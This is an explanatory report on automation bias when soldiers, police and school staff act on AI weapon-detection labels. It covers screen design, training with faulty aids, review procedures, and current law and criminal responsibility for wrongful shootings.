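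If a strike hit the wrong building, the cause could be a wrong label from Maven, an out-of-date map, an informant's false report or a commander's decision to accept the risk. The Patriot inquiries could separate such causes because they had radar data, wreckage and statements from the crews. An investigator of a Maven-assisted strike would need similar evidence of what the system displayed, what other intelligence the staff had, and how long they looked at it before approving the attack.

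## What the screen should show

The designer of a detector's screen decides how much of the software's uncertainty the gunner sees. If the software gives "rifle" a score of 0.55 and "camera" a score of 0.35, the screen can show the word "rifle", both words, the numbers, or only a box around the object. Some of these options take longer to read, and some make a real rifle easier to overlook.

### Telling users how reliable the system is

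Telling people beforehand how often the system is right is the least demanding measure, because it takes no time during the decision itself. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Defence R&D Canada tested this measure with a combat identification aid, a device that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises their experiments.

In the real device, a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device can report only "unknown", because the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Bryant writes that soldiers seem to have difficulty relying appropriately on such an imperfect aid.

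How much an "unknown" label should count against someone depends on who else is nearby. Suppose one in ten friendly transponders fails and 100 people are in the area.

| People in the area | "Unknown" results | Share who are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 80 friends, 10 civilians, 10 enemies | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 | 36% |
| 10 friends, 80 civilians, 10 enemies | 1 + 80 + 10 = 91 | 11% |

The device works equally well in both areas. But a soldier who learned its reliability in the first area would be about three times as alarmed by "unknown" in the second as they should be.

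Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who studied the effect of disclosing reliability, needed a way to tell too much reliance from too little. They used signal detection theory to compare each participant's cut-off for shooting with the best possible one. They could calculate the best one because they knew how often enemies appeared and what each outcome was worth. If F is the harm of wrongly shooting and M the harm of wrongly holding fire, the evidence a soldier needs from the person's appearance after an "unknown" result is:

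strength of evidence needed = (F ÷ M) × (share of "unknowns" who are not enemies ÷ share who are)

Suppose F is nine times M. If 80% of "unknowns" are enemies, the soldier needs evidence of 2.25 to 1 (9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8). If only 60% are enemies, the soldier needs 6 to 1. A soldier who fires on evidence of 3 to 1 in both situations is relying on "unknown" slightly too little in the first and much too much in the second.

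Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. They trusted it more when they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it, so a mistaken belief could lead them to rely on it too much or too little. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. A second experiment used a simulated aid that was closer to real prototypes in how soldiers activated it and how it gave its results. These changes affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance, which is a reason to measure how people use a display as well as how much they trust it.

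The same team later studied an aid closer to vision AI. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes soldiers surrounded by screens, looking through a rifle sight that drew yellow boxes around some of the targets. The experimenters told them beforehand how reliable the boxes were, usually between 50% and 100%, and which kind of target the system was more likely to detect. Hollands told Motherboard that participants who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Participants also detected targets much better with the boxes, whichever kind the system favored.

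Jamieson concluded that such a system "doesn't have to be perfect" as long as soldiers understand its limits. That conclusion is fair for spotting people but weaker for deciding who they are. Taking a known bias into account when identifying targets improves accuracy on average, but a soldier who has learned that the boxes usually mark friends may also mistake an enemy in a box for a friend.

Information about the system seems more useful than feedback about the user's own trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that making an automated aid more transparent had benefits, but that feedback designed to calibrate people's trust did not help them use the aid more accurately.

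Users also need to be given the right figures. As the earlier camera network showed, a detector can be right about nearly every harmless object and still produce mostly false alarms. The gunner needs one figure for how often an alert is right and another for how often a real weapon produces no alert, because a single "accuracy" figure gives neither.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a reliability figure, which describes the system in general, a confidence score describes one label. People respond to such scores. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) describes an experiment in which 41 people looked for targets with an aid that stated a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. The experimenters presented the aid as either an expert or a novice. Participants complied more readily when it was presented as an expert and stated high confidence.

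That response is useful only if the scores are calibrated. With the earlier nine-to-one ratio of harms, a gunner should be at least 90% certain before shooting. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with a rifle is an attacker, and that the screen shows a score of 0.90 but labels with that score are right only 75% of the time. Shooting then has an expected harm of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, while holding fire has an expected harm of 0.75. A gunner who believed the score would shoot, which has three times the expected harm of holding fire, but might have looked again if the screen had shown no score.

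Even a score that is calibrated on average can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) separates uncertainty about an ambiguous picture from uncertainty about an unfamiliar one. A blurred object that could be a rifle or a camera is ambiguous, and further training may not help because the picture lacks the details needed to tell which it is. An unusual lens that was not in the training pictures is unfamiliar, but the software could learn to recognise it.

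One technique that Tomsett and colleagues describe, evidential learning, keeps the two apart by estimating how much evidence the software has for each label. In an invented example, the software has 90 units of evidence for "rifle" and 10 for "camera" in one picture, and 1.8 and 0.2 units in another. The score is the share of evidence for "rifle":

90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 0.90 and 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.90

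Both pictures get the same score, but almost no evidence supports the second score. If the amounts of evidence define a probability distribution for the true share, its standard deviation is about 0.03 for the first picture and 0.17 for the second. A screen that printed "rifle, 90%" for both would hide this difference. It could instead print "unfamiliar object" for the second.

Tomsett and colleagues argue, without reporting an experiment, that soldiers in a coalition may have to use another country's software on scenes unlike its training data, with no time to learn its weaknesses. They propose that the software indicate, case by case, when its training gives it too little basis for an answer. This requires detecting that a picture is unfamiliar, which they call an unsolved technical problem.

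Numbers also take time to interpret. Gardony and colleagues recommend frequencies such as "1 out of 10", which convey uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. A detector could show ten small squares with nine filled in. Gardony and colleagues also describe animated displays that show possible outcomes one after another. These might help an analyst who has an hour, but a gunner may have to act before the second outcome appears.

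### Fading boxes and graded alarms

A graphic can show the same information without a number. In the Toronto team's third experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of showing how reliable the aid's feedback was. One was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. They also varied whether this information was part of the friend-or-unknown signal or separate from it.

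The fading graphic made participants better at telling friends from enemies. Combining reliability and identity in one signal made their reliance more appropriate than showing them separately did. Both results support using a box that fades as the label becomes less certain, rather than a bold box with a small gauge beside it. A faint box takes no longer to see, but it could lead a gunner to overlook a rifle that the software had labelled with low confidence.

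Graded alarms apply the same idea to alerts, with a strong signal for high scores and a weaker one for lower scores. The earlier invented network recorded 10 million sightings, five of them real guns. Splitting its alerts by score gives these results:

| Score | Real guns, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 3.00 | 10 | 23% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.50 | 90 | 1.6% |
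| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 | 900 | 0.05% |

With one kind of alert for everything above 0.5, a reviewer would know only that about 0.5% of alerts were real. Graded alerts let the reviewer look first at the 13 or so that matter most, but about 39% of the guns trigger only a weaker alert. If reviewers come to ignore the weaker alerts, they will miss about as many guns as they would with a threshold of 0.9, even though the system will have recorded those guns as reported.

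### Describing the object without naming a weapon

A screen can show "object in hand, not identified" instead of "rifle". The gunner then knows where to look but still has to judge what the object is. The closest evidence is Taylor's dispatch experiment, in which wrongly reporting a gun more than doubled the shootings of a man holding a phone. Taylor did not test a message about an unidentified object, so his results don't show whether such a message would also lead to more shootings.

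The gunner may read "not identified" as "probably hostile", as the crew of the Vincennes did under the heading "unidentified assumed hostile". Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they identified friends or neutral people as hostile somewhat more often, though the effect was marginal, and they were not significantly better at recognising real enemies. A red box with a vague caption might act as a similar warning. A neutral colour would be safer, and so would a caption that makes clear the software has not classified the object.

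Vague wording also has a disadvantage when the object is a rifle, because a gunner who would have reacted at once to the word "rifle" has to recognise the weapon unaided. Designers could name the weapon only when the evidence is strong and use neutral wording otherwise, but an object misidentified as a rifle with high confidence would still be labelled "rifle".

### Several names, or none

When two labels have similar scores, the screen can show both. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which labels to include. A developer runs the detector on, say, 99 new pictures of known objects and records the score that each correct label received. If the 90th highest of those scores is 0.30, the screen will show every label that scores at least 0.30.

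- Rifle 0.55, camera 0.35: "rifle or camera"
- Rifle 0.87, camera 0.04: "rifle"
- Rifle 0.22, camera 0.20, umbrella 0.18: no name

The resulting prediction sets will contain the correct name at least 90% of the time on average, if the new pictures come from the same conditions as the 99. This average can hide poor results for one category. If 95% of the objects are phones and the sets include the correct name for 94% of them, the overall figure stays above 89% even if the sets never include the correct name for a camera.

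The second line of the list describes the gunner's original problem. The software scored the photographer's camera at 0.87 for "rifle", so a prediction set would contain only that wrong name. Showing several names helps when no name scores high, but not when a wrong one does. Catching that error requires software that can detect when an object is unfamiliar, as Tomsett and colleagues propose.

In the third line, the software detects an object but does not label it. It should still draw a box, because otherwise the gunner can't tell this case from one where the software detected nothing. If the software failed to label 20 of every 100 rifles and drew no boxes around them, it would add 20 misses. Boxes would at least give the gunner a reason to look at all 20.

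A label with two names, such as "rifle or camera", takes longer to read than a label with one, and it will sometimes appear over a real rifle. The Toronto experiments did not test labels with more than one name, so they don't show how soldiers would respond to them. Some people may act as if the more dangerous name were correct.

### Highlights on the view itself

Augmented reality software adds marks directly to what the soldier sees. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested how marking errors affect a search. Their 140 participants, students and online workers, clicked on every tank they could find in still pictures of grassland, where icons marked the supposed tanks. For one group the errors were unmarked tanks, and for the other they were houses marked as tanks. Reliability varied from 25% to 100% in six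 steps.

Wrong marks hurt performance more than missing marks did, and errors did more harm when the objects were far away. A wrong mark, such as a bright icon over a house, draws the eye to the wrong place, while a missing mark leaves the picture as it would have been without the system. Monfort and colleagues also cite an earlier search experiment in which a system that missed up to 70% of targets still helped people find more targets than they did alone.

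When their aid missed an event, Skitka's students did worse than students who had no aid. But they also had a second task, while the people looking for tanks only had to search. A gunner who is also driving or talking on the radio is more like Skitka's students.

The two groups are also hard to compare because they differed in how many tanks they were searching for as well as in the kind of error. At 25% reliability, one group had 36 tanks to find, nine of them marked, while the other had nine tanks, all marked, and 27 marked houses. The participants also had no time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong icon affects someone who has two seconds to decide.

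The type of error and the distance affected participants' performance more than their trust or sense of workload. Monfort and colleagues suggest that soldiers may not notice how much a display is hurting their performance. If so, asking users whether they like a new screen is a poor way to test it.

### The original image beside the label

Users can reject a label more easily when they can see what it refers to. The officials in Baltimore County could see this, but the participants in Holbrook's experiments could not.

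Neither case compares a screen that shows the original image with one that doesn't. People can also make mistakes when they can see the object, as Omnilert's reviewer, the school principal and the Canberra cadets did.

The image should be free of boxes and scores, since a thick outline can cover a camera's neck strap or the end of its lens. A school reviewer has room for two versions of a picture, but a gunner would have to look away from the person in the street to check a second panel. It would be better to keep the gunner's main view clear and put the label at its edge. An enlarged view from another camera would add more information than a second copy of the same frame.

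### Why an explanation can make things worse

Some systems also show the basis for a label, for instance by highlighting the part of the picture that influenced it most. Tomsett and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which this helps. An analyst sees that the software identified an enemy vehicle from its camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on several kinds of vehicle, so the label may be wrong.

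To reject the label, the analyst needed information the software lacked and time to think about it. Suppose the screen highlights the photographer's long lens as the reason for "rifle". A gunner who already half believes the label may now see a barrel. The explanation makes the label look better supported, but it adds no evidence because it comes from the same image and the same mistaken calculation.

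Explanations can also misrepresent how the software reached its answer. Tomsett and colleagues note that many methods for explaining a neural network's output after the fact are hard to validate, and that some fail basic checks. The explanation may be meaningless for an unfamiliar object, so they want the software to report its uncertainty as well.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias. They found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. They favour designs that get users to actively check the advice.

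Checking takes time, however. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study could check the AI's reasons against the rules of the puzzle, but when they were under time pressure and saw the advice first, their answers still matched most of the bad recommendations.

### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Another way to make people check is to withhold the advice until they have thought about the problem. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a pictured meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

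People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the screen showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, though they still sometimes followed it. The designs that reduced this error most got the worst ratings, and the benefit was mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An army that chose its displays by user ratings might therefore reject the most effective ones.

In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, answering first added about 14 seconds per puzzle for people under time pressure. That delay is modest for a puzzle, but the gunner may not have 14 seconds in total.

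Delaying the label causes more missed threats when attackers act sooner. If a real attacker would fire first in one two-second wait out of ten, as assumed earlier, and the danger stays constant, the attacker would fire first in 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23%, of five-second delays and under 3% of half-second delays. These figures apply only to gunners who need the label to notice a rifle, because a gunner who has already recognised one can still fire during the delay.

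### The camera scene with 2 seconds and with 20

The table applies the measures to the opening scene, where the camera scored 0.87 for "rifle". The judgements about time are estimates, because nobody has tested all the measures against the same two deadlines.

| Measure | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability explained beforehand | Usable | Usable | Simulated combat |
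| Confidence as a number | Too slow to weigh up | Usable if calibrated for the local scene | Target-detection task |
| Box that fades with uncertainty | Usable | Usable | Simulated combat |
| "Object in hand, not identified" | Usable if the gunner knows the phrase | Usable | No direct test; dispatch messages are the nearest evidence |
| Two possible names | Doubtful | Usable | Not in the Toronto combat experiments |
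| Original image | Only as the main view | Usable, with an enlargement or second angle | No controlled comparison in the cases above |
| Own judgement first | No time for a question | Usable | Logic puzzles and meal choices |
| Explanation of the label | No | Only if the gunner can check it | Mostly office and medical decisions |

The evidence for the last two measures is the least connected to weapons. The comparisons that support asking for a judgement first had people solve puzzles or assess pictures of food on a computer, and much of the evidence on explanations comes from similarly slow work. The evidence for the fading graphic is more relevant, because Neyedli and colleagues tested it in a simulated combat task.

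With only two seconds to decide, the gunner needs one unobstructed picture and very little text. The software draws a thin box beside the hands without covering the object. If it detects that the lens is unlike anything in its training pictures, it prints "not identified" in a neutral colour, and the gunner spends the remaining second and a half looking at the object. Otherwise, the word "rifle" appears over the camera as before, and only the picture and what the gunner has already learned about such labels can weaken the word's effect.

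If the gunner has 20 seconds and the person is not an immediate danger, the screen can follow a different sequence. At the constant risk assumed above, a real attacker would fire first in about 65% of 20-second waits, so the longer wait suits a gunner behind armour or someone watching from a distance. The screen first shows the scene with an unnamed box, and the gunner presses a key for "weapon", "harmless" or "unsure". After about five seconds, the software adds its label and an enlarged view, from a second camera if there is one. If the gunner pressed "harmless" and the label is "rifle", the screen marks the disagreement and keeps both answers visible. The gunner then has well over ten seconds to look for the neck strap and watch where the person points the lens.

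## Training, procedures and rules

Armies, police forces and schools decide how people train with a detector before they have to act on its labels. They also set procedures that can give people twenty seconds to decide instead of two. Governments can require them to improve both the training and the procedures.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check a machine more carefully after seeing it make mistakes. Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, and these participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues. That is about five people, so the experiment provides stronger evidence about checking than about errors.

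Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a similar experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, to test whether seeing one kind of failure protects people against another. They warned 24 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one. The results cover 23 students because one ignored the instructions.

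| Error in the test | Saw missed faults in training | Received only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little to prevent the first omission error. After the warned students experienced one miss during the test, they handled the next almost as well as the other group. But experiencing misses did not help either group catch the wrong diagnosis. A gunner who trains with software that overlooks rifles will probably scan the road more carefully but still believe a false "rifle" label.

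A later experiment tested operators a week after their training. Those who had trained with an aid prone to misses showed very high automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. The differences in trust that training had produced also disappeared during the three-hour test.

People who have seen an aid give a wrong diagnosis seem less likely to follow the next wrong one. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, two of those 44 students followed it (about 5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (about 20%). Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but the students' checking stayed nearly complete throughout. The longest sessions included only about two hours of work with the aid, so it's unclear whether people would keep checking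 after months of correct labels.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still followed the second wrong diagnosis.

Trainees also need to learn what a contradiction looks like. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues report, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had opened about as many readings but spent longer on those that didn't fit the diagnosis. Only telling gunners to look again may therefore achieve little. Showing them pictures of objects that are labeled "rifle" but have a neck strap would be better.

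### When training makes people ignore a good system

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), warn that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, the opposite fault to relying on it too much. These false alarms often occur because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the danger was.

Failure training can also make gunners trust the real system too little, because instructors have to exaggerate how often it fails. If one label in 100 is wrong, a trainee who sees 50 labels has a 61% chance of seeing no error. Suppose the instructor therefore makes 20 in every 100 labels wrong, and the software has evidence the gunner lacks. A gunner who thinks there is a 20% chance that a person has a rifle should raise that to 50% after a "rifle" label from the training system, but to 96% after the same label from the real system. A gunner who assumed the training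 error rate in the field would badly underrate the real label.

Instructors can reduce automation bias by telling trainees both of an aid's error rates. In the Toronto combat experiments, telling participants the aid's true reliability led them to rely on it appropriately. Simply teaching people to distrust machines is riskier. Coco (2023) warns in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that this can lead to inconsistent practice and to accidents in which people reject correct outputs.

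A general course on AI cannot replace practice with the system's errors. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but their greater skill at the task could explain much of the difference.

Training also goes out of date when a developer changes the software. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to requalify users, and describe Tesla's December 2023 update to its driver-assistance software, which added alerts for inattentive drivers to two million cars. Tesla provided no training with the update, only a written summary that drivers could skip. US regulators opened a new investigation the following April. An updated weapon detector could likewise stop mislabelling cameras as rifles but start mislabelling tripods, so a gunner trained on the old version would watch for the wrong mistake.

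### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka's first experiment linked wrong decisions to participants' feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made participants accountable for different parts of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Coco notes that the effect of accountability remains controversial.

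The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. If alert reviewers get into trouble only for missing guns, they have a reason to forward every doubtful picture. If following the software excuses a mistake but overriding it does not, they have a reason to defer to the software. To encourage checking, a supervisor would have to review false alarms, misses and correct decisions by the same standard, including cases where the reviewer followed the software and happened to be right.

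Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain in full why they approved a machine's target or declined to veto it. An analyst with an hour can write that explanation before a strike, but a gunner can give one only afterwards, when knowing the outcome may change how they remember the decision.

### When a second reviewer helps

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had not announced (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

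A second reviewer may add little if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that each reviewer wrongly approves 100 of every 1,000 false weapon labels. If their mistakes were unrelated, only ten false labels would get past both, but the number would approach 100 as their mistakes overlapped more.

In practice, both reviewers are likely to struggle with the same pictures. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures are so misleading that each reviewer approves 82% of them, while each approves only 2% of the other 900. One reviewer still approves 100 in total, but the number approved by both is now:

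(100 × 0.82 × 0.82) + (900 × 0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 68

If the second reviewer can also see the first verdict, and defers to it in half the cases where they would have disagreed, the second review removes only 16 of the 100 errors instead of 90, leaving 84.

Hiding the first verdict brings the figure back to 68. Lowering it much further requires separate evidence, such as a witness, a radio call to someone nearby or a camera at another angle, which may show that what looked like a pistol is a crumpled bag.

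Adding a second reviewer also has drawbacks. If both reviewers must approve an alert and each wrongly rejects 5% of real guns, they could stop almost 10% of true alerts. The second review takes time, which a school's safety office is more likely to have than a gunner under fire. When there is time, the second reviewer should get the unmarked image, preferably from another camera, and record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

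### Procedures that buy time and keep doubt visible

Police officers can often gain time by stopping at a distance, behind a car or a wall. At the rate of attack assumed earlier, a real attacker would fire first in about 65% of 20-second waits in the open. If cover cuts the danger at each moment to a tenth of what it is in the open, the figure falls to about 10%, roughly the same as for a two-second wait in the open.

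This reasoning applies when an alert is the only sign of an attack. If officers hear gunfire or have a witness to a shooting, people inside the building could die while officers wait. The student at Antioch High School fired ten shots in 17 seconds.

The table sets out this and other procedures, with the closest evidence from the experiments and cases described so far.

| Procedure | How it would work | Closest evidence |
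|---|---|---|
| Distance and cover | Officers look from a protected position before approaching | Not tested with software alerts; Correll's players made fewer errors with a longer deadline |
| Honest dispatch wording | The dispatcher says "unconfirmed software alert, no witness" | Taylor tested definite reports of a gun or phone, but not an uncertain one |
| Recall of cancelled alerts | The cancellation follows the alert to everyone who received it, including officers on the way | Not tested; the Kenwood case shows the cost of a lost cancellation |
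| One named decision-maker | Only that person, or a named deputy, can turn an alert into a police call | Not tested; Kenwood's principal went to an officer after safety staff had cancelled the alert |
| Log of errors and near misses | Staff record each alert, each verdict and what the object was | Not tested as a way to reduce errors |

The dispatch wording would be the easiest to test. Taylor could repeat his experiment with a third kind of update, which tells officers that software has reported a gun but nobody has confirmed it. Officers might then react too slowly to a real gun, although officers in his experiment who were wrongly told that the person had a phone still fired when it was a gun.

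A recall works only if people forward a link to the alert's current status instead of a screenshot. Using one app for all alerts, as the Inspector General advised, would make this easier. The dispatch system also has to keep the alert's reference number, because a dispatcher can't look up the alert from the description "person with a weapon" alone.

Near misses reveal faults before anyone dies. In 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the response, correctly judged it a false alarm. At Kenwood, three officials caught the detector's mistake within minutes. If staff record only alerts that lead to a police response, they lose evidence they need to calculate precision and choose examples for training. The log should also include weapons that people found without an alert, since a record of alerts alone can't reveal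 weapons the detector missed.

### What the rules say about automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, and disregard or override that output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule resembles the independent second review described above, but it does not cover weapon labels.

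These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect the photographer in the opening scene. Schools and police are not excluded, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not explicitly include weapon detection, so a school's gun detector might fall outside Article 14.

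Even where it applies, a requirement to be aware of automation bias is weak. In tests by Bahner and colleagues, a warning alone did little to stop students from overlooking the first fault that the aid missed.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The military has wide discretion over what counts as "appropriate", and the directive does not set a minimum time for checking a target. Because the directive covers weapons, software that only recommends targets to staff may fall outside it.

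The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers military AI in general, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding. It also lets states decide what the training should contain, so either a lecture or practice with wrong labels would satisfy the provision's wording.

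States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Kahn and colleagues report that a May 2025 provisional text from the treaty's expert group called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group later agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

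The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without settling that point. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

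About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The clause on automation bias could therefore still change, disappear or become non-binding advice.

A binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons might not cover a gunner who uses labeling software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines these weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that mislabels a camera as a rifle but leaves the decision to fire to a person does not fit that definition. Existing humanitarian law still applies to the gunner and requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and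 take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

### Is the operator criminally responsible?

Coco considers what would have happened if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hit a civilian aircraft instead. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends civilians to be the target. A crew that believed a machine's false report of a missile would lack the necessary knowledge and intent. Their belief would count as a mistake of fact, which must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may doubt that the accused really held a very unreasonable belief.

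Other courts and national laws sometimes use lower standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough, which means knowingly accepting the possibility of a forbidden result. Negligence requires less, because a person can be negligent without noticing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies Coco's analysis to a gunner who shoots a civilian photographer during a war.

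| What the gunner thought | ICC standard (intent and knowledge) | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a civilian and fired anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspected the label was wrong but fired | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably guilty |
| Believed the label and did not look, although the lens was plain | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
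| Believed the label, and nothing available contradicted it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The more a gunner trusts the software, the harder it is to convict the gunner under the ICC standard. Some scholars would close this gap by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, but Coco notes that no ICC ruling has accepted this reading. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of recklessly committing an international crime.

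Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence offence for people who operate such weapons, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Sentences could be lower than for intentional crimes. Either might encourage operators to take more care, but strict liability would also punish a gunner who could not have known better. A negligence offence would distinguish that gunner from one who never looked, but the court would need to know what the screen showed and how long the gunner had to decide.

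### Blame for the pace and the thresholds

Operators' mistakes often start with decisions made by other people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said that training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, an operator confirmed the engagement, so a human formally made the decision. But a crew with a minute to decide and little practice at rejecting a label has limited control over the result.

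The law makes it hard to hold commanders responsible for an operator's mistake. Command responsibility normally requires that human subordinates have committed a crime, so if the operator was honestly mistaken and committed none, the commander may also escape liability. The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a prohibited act should be enough, even if no subordinate is personally guilty. Coco reports that their view has little support in practice or case law.

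There is still a good argument for judging commanders by their own decisions. A commander who accepts a 90% confidence level for a long list of targets can expect, before the first strike, that some will be wrong, while an analyst who sees one plausible name may not foresee any error. The commander can also demand a higher threshold or allow more time for checks, which the analyst usually can't. Accepting some risk of error is not automatically criminal, because even careful attacks involve uncertainty. But a commander who knew the error rate and allowed only seconds for each review would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

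The inquiry should also examine developers and buyers if they concealed a known weakness or chose a threshold without considering false alarms. None of this excuses a gunner who fired without looking despite having 20 seconds, a sharp picture and no immediate danger.

Investigators can also trust a machine too much. The UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. After a wrongful shooting, the software's log might show a "rifle" label and four seconds in which the gunner could have checked it. Investigators should compare that log with the original video and other records before using it against the gunner.
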